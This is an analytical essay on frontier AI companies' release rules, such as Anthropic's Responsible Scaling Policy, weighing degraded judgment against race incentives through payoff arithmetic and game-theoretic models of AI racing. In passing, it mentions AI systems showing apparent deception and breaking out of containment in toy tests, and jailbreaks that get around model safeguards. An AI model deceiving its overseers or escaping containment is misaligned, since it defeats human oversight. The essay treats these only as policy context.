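# Why bind AI release decisions in advance: poor judgment under pressure or rational racing

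## What release rules are and the two reasons for making them binding

A release rule is a rule that an AI company writes in advance about when it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published such rules since September 2023. Anthropic's are called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The rules deal mainly with catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of them concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

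A company could do without a release rule and decide about each model when it is ready, but the people deciding would then be under pressure from a approaching launch date and close competitors. That pressure can cause degraded judgment, where they believe the risk is lower than their evidence supports. It can also create race incentives, where releasing is the better choice for the company even when it has estimated the risk correctly. Both are reasons to make a release rule hard to break, but a rule that addresses one may be useless against the other.

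### One if-then commitment in detail

Most release rules rest on if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguard Y in place or delay its work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In it, X is the ability to advise a malicious amateur so well that the amateur has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%.

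Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

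Testers can't directly measure whether a model would help amateurs build a weapon, because that would mean asking amateurs to build one. Instead, they use laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, most often, sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easier version probably lacks the capability. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has it, so someone at the company has to judge what the score means.

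The first published policy, from Anthropic (2023), committed the company to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. The tests were designed to give early warning, with a safety margin of about six times. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided that the test was too cautious and the model was not close to the danger level, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. So even a fairly strict if-then commitment leaves a judgment to people who know the consequences of each answer.

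### From one company to twelve, and into law

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and would like all frontier developers to have such policies. A week after the policy appeared, METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR already expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

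Governments quickly took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below thresholds set beforehand (text reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment primer). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published policy, and the number was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the documents for *Silent Revision*.

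METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve against 65 criteria and gave the best 34% and the median 18%. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to practise, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. They also found that most developers use loose phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and this finding does not depend on the choice of criteria.

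Since then the rules have gained some legal force. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. As Stelling and colleagues note, it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In California the developer still writes its own rule and may change it if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days.

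### Precommitment, discretion and escape clauses

Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices now, so that a foreseen choice becomes impossible or less attractive. An example is handing the car keys to a friend before a party. The alternative is to keep discretion, which means leaving a decision to whoever has to make it when the time comes, with the information available then, such as by waiting until midnight to decide whether to drive.

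There is a real argument for discretion, because release rules cover models that do not exist yet. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it" and put off defining its higher danger levels until it got nearer to them. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and safeguards then in use might look ill-conceived after another year or two. A rule that nobody could change would lock in any such mistakes.

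Precommitment comes in degrees. A company that breaks a published promise loses some reputation. Anthropic's first policy went further by requiring that any change be approved by the board of directors, after consultation with a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and appear in the public document before it took effect. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, since a firm that needs next quarter's launch to pay its bills is unlikely to stop. A law with fines strengthens the commitment further. But a rule that the developer can amend binds only as tightly as its amendment procedure. Zhu traced 710 commitments across successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure deserves some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu counted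 any commitment that moved in both directions as weakened, but the tendency toward weaker commitments is still strong.

An escape clause lets a developer relax its rule under stated conditions, usually because a rival has no equal safeguards. Karnofsky suggested a clause that would free a developer from its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed a stricter version that would first require the developer to exhaust other means of stopping its rivals, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

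Anthropic's original clause was narrower than either. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under a footnote, Anthropic could not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and that the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause.

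A clause of this sort shows that its drafters foresaw that a rival's conduct could make the rule too burdensome to keep, but they did not provide for their successors misreading the evidence.

### A model of the release decision

A little arithmetic separates the two diagnoses. Take a developer with a finished model and a choice between releasing it and holding it back. Four quantities enter its decision:

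- B is the ordinary gain from release, such as revenue, users and prestige.
- R is the loss that the developer avoids by not falling behind its rivals.
- q is the probability of disaster that its decision-makers believe in.
- L is the loss that the developer itself would bear in a disaster, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or bankruptcy.

The developer releases when

B + R > qL

that is, when what it gains by releasing exceeds the loss it expects. A fifth quantity, p, is the probability of disaster that the evidence supports. It does not appear in the inequality, because people act on what they believe. It serves as the standard for judging q. Under degraded judgment, q has slipped below p. Under race incentives, q may equal p exactly, and R is large enough to tip the sum.

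Let B = 2 and L = 100, say in billions of dollars, and let p = 0.05. Suppose first that the developer has no rivals to worry about (R = 0) and judges the risk accurately (q = 0.05). Release would bring in 2 but carry an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the developer holds back without needing a rule.

If the decision-makers persuade themselves that the risk is 1%, the expected loss falls to 1 while the gain is still 2, so they release the model. With these numbers, they would release it if they believed the risk was anything below 2%, so they don't have to believe it is harmless.

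If the developer instead has the accurate belief but faces rivals, with R = 6, the gain from release is 8 against an expected loss of 5, so it releases even though it understands the risk. It would do the same for any R above 3.

The last two cases look the same to an observer. In one, the developer has made an error that better information or calmer judgment could correct. In the other, the developer has made no error, and telling the board again that the risk is 5% would change nothing because the board already believes it.

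Developers also appeal to R. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 revision was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to build safeguards while others did not. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise pairs collective action among the laboratories with government interventions that "shift incentives". Such statements are weak evidence about the size of R, because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in blaming its competitors.

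Neither diagnosis excludes the other. Belief can be right or wrong, race incentives can be present or absent, and all four combinations can occur:

| | No race incentives (R = 0) | Race incentives (R = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief right (q = 0.05)** | Gain 2, expected loss 5: holds back | Gain 8, expected loss 5: releases |
| **Belief wrong (q = 0.01)** | Gain 2, expected loss 1: releases | Gain 8, expected loss 1: releases |

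When the developer's belief is wrong and race incentives are present, either one is enough to cause the release. The developer still releases if only the belief is corrected (8 against 5) or only the race is removed (2 against 1). A reformer who fixed one and saw no change in behaviour might conclude that the diagnosis was wrong, when it had only missed the other cause.

Milder versions of the two can also combine to produce a release. If q has slipped only to 0.03 and R is only 1.5, the comparison favors release, 3.5 against 3. With accurate beliefs, the same R would not be enough (3.5 against 5), and without the race, the same misjudgment would not be enough (2 against 3). Since the release required both, it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

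The table also leaves out a possible link between belief and incentives. A developer with a lot to lose by waiting has a motive to believe the risk is small.

The two diagnoses also leave out a third possible cause, ordinary profit. If B were 6, the developer would release for profit alone, even with accurate beliefs and no rivals. The example keeps B small to isolate the other two causes, but B may be larger in real launches.

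L counts only the developer's own losses, which cannot exceed what the company has, and leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose other people would lose 900 in the same disaster. At a 5% probability, their expected loss is 45, nine times the developer's own, but the developer compares only 8 with 5. Calling a release under race incentives "rational" therefore means only that it serves the developer. Much of R is also not a gain to the world, because the developer is largely keeping what a competitor would otherwise have won.

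### The author of the rule and the person who wants to break it

A binding rule lets an earlier decision override a later one. Whether that is justified depends on what changed between the two.

Suppose the belief about the risk changed. The rule's author put the risk at 5%, the executive puts it at 1% on the eve of the launch, and the evidence has supported 5% throughout. Then the two disagree about a fact and the author is right, so binding leaves the decision with the better judge. But this assumes that the evidence stayed the same. The executive has seen test results that the author could not have seen, and someone learning honestly from reassuring results could also move from 5% to 1%. In that case p has fallen along with q, and the rule enforces an outdated estimate.

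Suppose instead that R changed. The author wrote the rule when no launch was near and no rival was about to overtake, but the executive decides when a launch is near and a rival is about to overtake. Both put the risk at 5%. The author was no wiser than the executive, but had less to lose by being careful. With the same rivals and the same 8 against 5, the author would release too.

It is harder to see why the earlier decision should take precedence here, but there are two possible reasons. First, the rule's author had little at stake in the race, and so may have chosen something closer to what the people who would suffer the disaster would have wanted. That justifies the rule for their sake but gives the developer no reason of its own to keep it. Second, the author may have expected rivals to adopt the same rule, as Anthropic said it hoped in 2023, and so written it for a world in which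 R would stay small. If rivals did not adopt it, the condition that made the rule reasonable for the developer no longer holds.

Anyone who wants to bind a release decision in advance therefore needs to explain whether the person who wrote the rule had better judgment at the time or only faced different payoffs.

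## The case that judgment worsens as release approaches

People who think judgment worsens as release approaches say that whoever wrote the rule had better judgment than whoever decides at release. They believe a company sees a risk more clearly while the decision is still far off than once it has a finished model and a launch date.

People who make this case often borrow an image from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a reputation as this kind of restraint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the policy's revision, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for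 this. In the forum discussion of the piece, a critic recalled hearing employees use the same image more than a dozen times. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits what Karnofsky concedes.

A risk threshold limits the risk itself, unlike a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting the acceptable risk in advance may prevent motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they have an interest in reaching. A company that waits until it knows how risky its model is can persuade itself that this much risk is acceptable.

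William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's alignment teams, makes a harsher version of this case in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that people who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about what might go wrong. He recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level, meaning it could endanger humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release one unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. No such model existed yet, but the executive wanted to keep the option of releasing one later, and Saunders did not trust the company to judge when to use that option.

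### The argument in four premises

Together, these views amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A company judges risk better when a release is distant than when it is near.
2. The errors it makes near a release lean towards releasing.
3. The evidence about a model's risk is ambiguous enough to permit those errors.
4. A rule written earlier can carry the better judgment forward.

The argument needs all four. If errors near a launch led companies to delay safe models as often as to release dangerous ones, better testing would be a more natural remedy than a rule that can only hold models back. If the evidence were clear, a hopeful executive would immediately see the mistake in the test results. And a calm judgment made earlier doesn't help if the resulting rule doesn't fit the model that is eventually built.

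### Pressure near a launch and the direction of error

Experiments give modest support to the claims that pressure harms judgment and biases it toward what people want. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), pooled 32 datasets covering 1,829 people. Participants stressed in a laboratory before a decision task took more risks and made worse choices, but the average difference was only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The evidence that people expect what they want is less consistent. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found a strong effect in one type of card-drawing experiment and little evidence of one elsewhere. Both reviews cover individuals making small, quick choices. A company decides over weeks, using committees and specialist reports, and colleagues may catch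 one another's errors or share them. The size of any such effect in a company is unknown.

Karnofsky offers more direct evidence from inside Anthropic. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. All of this pressure favored release. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of pressure but not of error. He also had an interest in emphasizing the pressure, because he cites it as a reason to loosen the rule.

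Much of that pressure came from the rule itself. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, which would have been very expensive. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, described a milder form of this pressure in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. He said that safety teams are under the same pressure as product teams because missing safeguards can hold up a launch, and that about once a week someone from a safety team asked him when models would reach the level that requires those safeguards. He saw this as a strength of the policy because it gets safeguards built. But if pressure distorts judgment, it will also distort the judgment of the people who run the tests, so a strict rule can cause some of the misjudgment it is meant to prevent.

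Deciding far in advance can also lead to mistakes, typically promising too much. Anthropic's leaders gave their first policy serious attention. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the chief executive said he had spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months. But even people under no pressure can be careless about how hard a requirement will be to meet, because they don't have to meet it yet. Karnofsky recalls believing that companies could not protect their models from state-backed thieves if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal of preventing such theft anyway, partly because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do.

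### How much room the evidence leaves

The claim that the evidence is ambiguous has the best support of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed danger thresholds. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at stopping novices from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the space between those two findings a "grey zone" and expects developers to be in it for a long time.

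Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that a model might fail a test it would have passed if the researchers had tried a little harder, so a company needs its best people working on the tests. A team that hopes for a low score can therefore get one without falsifying anything. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the wording of Anthropic's policy left further room for interpretation, since much depended on whether thieves were "unlikely" to steal a model or whether access to it would "substantially" increase the risk of misuse.

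Saunders contrasts AI development with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but calculated beyond reasonable doubt that it would not. He thinks AI developers are unlikely to have theory that good and will have to rely on weaker grounds, from extensive tests that fail to find a danger to "vibes", the impression of people who have used the system a little and think it is probably fine.

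Ambiguous evidence leaves room for error, but a company can still choose caution. Anthropic did so in May 2025, although that meant adding safeguards it knew how to build rather than pausing. Ambiguity also makes errors hard to prove. If the evidence fits a risk of 1% about as well as a risk of 5%, an executive who settles on 1% has chosen the more convenient estimate without contradicting any test.

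### Elster and Schelling on the earlier and the later self

The hardest premise to defend is that a rule made earlier can preserve good judgment. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), treats passion as one of the main reasons people bind themselves. Passion can make people act against what they know, but it can also distort their beliefs about the consequences, and the degraded-judgment diagnosis describes this second effect. The remedies Elster discusses include removing options, attaching penalties to them and imposing delays.

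The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of self-management self-command, but he was less sure which self should be in command. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he considers a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during delivery, even if she asks for it then. If she does ask, the doctor has two conflicting requests, one made calmly and the other made knowing how much delivery hurts. Schelling did not assume that the doctor should always follow the earlier one.

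Binding a release decision in advance is harder to justify than Odysseus's choice to be tied to the mast. Circe had told him what the Sirens' song would do, the danger would end once the ship passed the island, and nothing he heard could have given him a good reason to steer for the rocks. People who write a release rule have no such foreknowledge, and whoever later wants to change course may have learned something important.

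*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows how hard the two cases are to tell apart. It imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system showed what looked like deception, broke out of containment in a toy example or became somewhat agentic. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay proposes that developers act as though they had made those commitments. If people in 2020 would have stopped at these points, standards have slipped as the capabilities arrived. But someone in 2020 could not have known how much a deceptive answer in a contrived test would matter, so developers may instead have corrected a naive standard. The list was also written after the events, which makes it weak evidence of what anyone would have promised at the time.

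A company also differs from Odysseus because it is made up of many people. Elster had once treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but by 2000 he stressed that the people who write them often bind others. Similarly, the employees who write a release rule may not be the executives who later want to break it. Anyone who argues that the company's earlier judgment should prevail is therefore partly arguing that some of its people should have power over others, and their calmer judgment is only one possible reason to give them that power.

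### The objection that breaking a rule may be learning

The main objection is that the person who makes the later decision knows more. Joseph gave 80,000 Hours the example of chess, where people wrongly thought that a machine that could master the game would be as smart as a human. He said a developer can design better tests as it gets closer to the capability in question. On this view, executives who break an old rule may have discovered that its author was mistaken.

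The earlier example can show what would be lost by stopping them. Suppose a developer with no rivals gains 2 from release and loses 100 in a disaster. The risk from its next model is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, and a test just before launch will show which. The average risk is 5%, so a rule based only on what the developer knows in advance would forbid release, and the payoff would be 0.

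An executive who reads the test honestly releases the model only if the risk is 1%. That yields 2 minus an expected loss of 1, and it happens half the time, so discretion is worth 0.5 on average. An executive who reads every result as 1% always releases, for an average payoff of 2 − 5 = −3. If b is the probability of getting the biased executive, discretion is worth

0.5(1 − b) − 3b

which is below zero when b is greater than 1/7. With these invented numbers, the fixed ban is better only if the chance of a badly biased reading is more than about 14%. A less informative test would lower that figure, because there would be less to learn by waiting, and so would a larger loss in a disaster.

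Karnofsky makes the fullest case against commitments made without enough knowledge of the future. He grants that the worry about motivated reasoning is "fair as far as it goes", but argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it foresaw enough to choose the right action. Otherwise, it makes the right action harder to take. Anthropic's old policy led staff to put a great deal of effort into preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. People understood the policy to require protection even against state-backed attackers for much more capable models. Such models might arrive within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that protection by then without pausing or doing something with a similar effect. Otherwise, staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements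 and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable tend to follow its wording and neglect its purpose.

He does credit the old policy with one partial success. It got Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) for certain dangerous uses. He now thinks commitments work best when they set goals like this one, which was ambitious but turned out to be achievable.

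This is a change of emphasis from his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on possible danger thresholds. He argued there that since AI companies were scaling up their systems without thorough analysis or consensus, they should commit to safeguards without waiting for either. By 2026 he had concluded that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought.

Karnofsky also thinks it is a mistake for one company to slow down when others won't. That argument is about race incentives and would hold even if Anthropic knew exactly how dangerous its models were. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it doesn't look like a decision made in the rush before a launch. His argument about ignorance therefore has to be answered on its merits, even by people who believe that judgment worsens near a threshold and may be suspicious when a senior employee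 who expects to reach one soon argues for flexibility.

### Binding the procedure and leaving the verdict open

A developer can fix in advance who will decide whether to release a model, on what evidence and after what delay, and leave the decision itself open. The people who decide can then learn from new evidence, but the executives who want to launch don't get to interpret it alone. Procedural safeguards were part of the idea from the beginning. METR wrote in 2023 that a good policy should ensure that changes to it don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

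Joseph drew a similar distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview. If a test were so easy that passing it was no evidence of danger, he thought it would be legitimate to ask the board to replace it. He found it hard to imagine anyone successfully arguing that Anthropic should skip the policy for one model because a lot of money was at stake. Either request could lead to the release of a model that the original rule would have stopped. A good procedure distinguishes the two requests by requiring people to give evidence-based reasons to someone who is free to reject them.

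That makes it especially important who decides. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part, and independent reviewers to check the case for release. He also wants the benefits to exceed the downsides by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, in case the calculation is wrong. He objected that OpenAI's chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could override its Safety Advisory Group. In a forum debate about the early policies, one participant argued that if decision-makers are likely to be overconfident, they should commit to defer to a process that is less often overconfident. A promise only to consult outsiders would add almost nothing, because a company that wanted their advice would ask for it anyway.

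Suppose the chance of a biased reading in the example above is 30%. Discretion is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.55, which is worse than a ban. If independent reviewers cut the chance to 5%, discretion with review is worth 0.5 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.325. The developer would do better with the reviewers than with a ban or full discretion, as long as the review itself reduced the payoff by less than 0.325.

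Other parts of a release procedure help less. Delay works well against anger or a craving, which fade with time, but commercial pressure lasts until the launch and may grow while a finished model sits unused. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends setting the acceptable level of risk in advance, which leaves a developer free to adopt better safeguards as it learns. But someone still has to estimate the risk, and a limit of 2% won't stop a developer that has persuaded itself to lower its estimate from 5% to 1%.

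Good reviewers may also be hard to find. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he would feel more comfortable with outside auditors, but that there was no established profession that everyone would trust to certify a model. Karnofsky calls external review experimental, and Anthropic's revised policy requires it only at a very high level of capability, although the company aims to start sooner.

Even excellent reviewers can correct only the estimate. A company that accepts their figure but keeps the final decision may still release the model because of what it would lose to its rivals by waiting.

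## The case that developers see the risk and race because it pays

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, warned of "a real risk" that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. It said the world may need a way to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier.

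The statement's 1,171 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it and that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

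The insiders who signed the statement recognize the danger, and most of them kept building the technology. Those positions are consistent if race incentives are strong enough. But signing a statement is easy, and someone who puts the risk at half its true level could also have signed. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders see both a serious risk and a race, but weak evidence that they have judged the size of the risk correctly.

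### Why racing can be best whatever a rival does

In this example, two developers each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell of the table lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds, the developer gets 3 by holding and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by holding and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, so the developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

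Neither developer has misjudged anything, because the payoffs already account correctly for the chance of a disaster. If one developer binds itself to hold back, its own payoff falls from 1 to 0 and its rival's rises from 1 to 4, so a developer with good judgment has no reason to make the promise.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use nearly the same table, with 2 instead of 1 for a mutual race, to present a view they later reject, that the United States should race to build AGI. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, because the argument depends only on their order.

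### When a developer would hold back if its rival did

Now lower the 4 to 2, so that racing alone pays less than holding back together.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival races, the developer should still race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. But if the rival holds, the developer now does better by holding too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. Neither developer wants to take advantage of the other's restraint, so each only needs assurance that the other will hold. This is why it is called an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

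How much assurance a developer needs depends on the payoffs. If t is the probability that the rival holds, then holding is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding is better when t is above one half. A developer that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of holding will race, and racing is rational given that belief, even though both developers would prefer that they both hold.

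A high enough risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models this for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Winning is worth W, losing to the rival is worth −W, and a disaster is worth −D to each side. Whoever builds superintelligence causes a disaster with probability q. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds it, both get 0.

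A side that races alone then gets (1 − q)W − qD on average. That is better than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint only if

q < W / (W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. With W = 1 and D = 9, the average payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold are as follows:

| One side's position | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
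|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Holds alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk, each side does best by racing alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while at 20% each does best if both hold back, which makes it an assurance game. But in both columns, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The rival's system could cause the disaster anyway, so holding back only removes the chance of winning. A higher risk therefore makes an agreement more attractive but gives neither side more reason to hold back alone.

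Hunter Ash, who opposes efforts to stop AI development, has argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold of 50% only when a disaster is as bad as winning is good, which seems to understate how bad losing control of the future would be. Readers of the essay raised a better objection, that winning could be worth an enormous amount to the people making the decision. A company leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see the decision as a choice between dying and living for a very long time. Nobody can measure the ratio of D to W, so two well-informed people can agree on the probability of disaster but disagree about which game they are in.

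The threshold is also higher for a company when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the company bears only a tenth of the harm. Its loss is then 0.9 times the value of winning, which raises the threshold from 10% to about 53%. Two companies could therefore be in an assurance game over a system that might kill everyone, including their own executives, but in a prisoner's dilemma over a model that might help a terrorist.

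Executives' statements do not settle which game they are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's, "I would prefer that." But in both games developers prefer joint restraint, with a payoff of 3, to a joint race, with a payoff of 1. The games differ in whether a developer would secretly race once its rivals had stopped, and a company that would do so has no reason to admit it.

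### A rival that races regardless

The two developers may also have different payoffs. For example, one may have the payoffs of the assurance game while the other still gets 4 by racing alone.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rival races whatever the developer does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the developer holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the developer races. The developer knows this, so it races too and gets 1 instead of 0. Only the rival wanted to take advantage of the other, but the result is the same as if both had. If the developer assures the rival that it will hold, it makes its own position worse, because the rival learns that it can get 4 by racing.

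Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's 2026 revision is close to this. He strongly denies that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't name these companies, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a company that pauses and falls back may lose influence over the others.

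A company that is behind might prefer that all companies race rather than all hold back, because a freeze would keep it behind. It would then not want even a perfectly enforced agreement, and someone would have to compel it or pay it to stop.

However, not every company or country that is behind will gamble, and the rivals to worry about are the strong and hostile ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that compete over risky technologies. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the one behind is not very capable, the state that is behind leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

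Merely suspecting that a rival will never stop can be enough to cause a race. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each stop at once if the other did, but that each suspect the other of being a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when both are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do.

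### Racing to the Precipice, step by step

In the tables, developers either hold or race. Real developers can also race a little more or a little less carefully, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
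2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

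When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. The leader would like to be careful, but if it chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could choose 0.49, finish first and have a 49% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. That happens at 0.3, because the other team could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 70%.

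In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. The other team could still overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.3. It already gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

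Every team in this model knows the true risk. The leader in the first case knows that the chance of disaster is 70% and accepts it. Enmity, e, plays the same part here as R does in the simpler release decision, where R is the loss a developer avoids by not falling behind. If e is 0, the teams have no reason to cut safety.

The model's most surprising result is about information. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and let μ be 2. The formulas give a probability of disaster of:

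- 0 if no team knows any capability, including its own
- 1/3 if each team knows only its own
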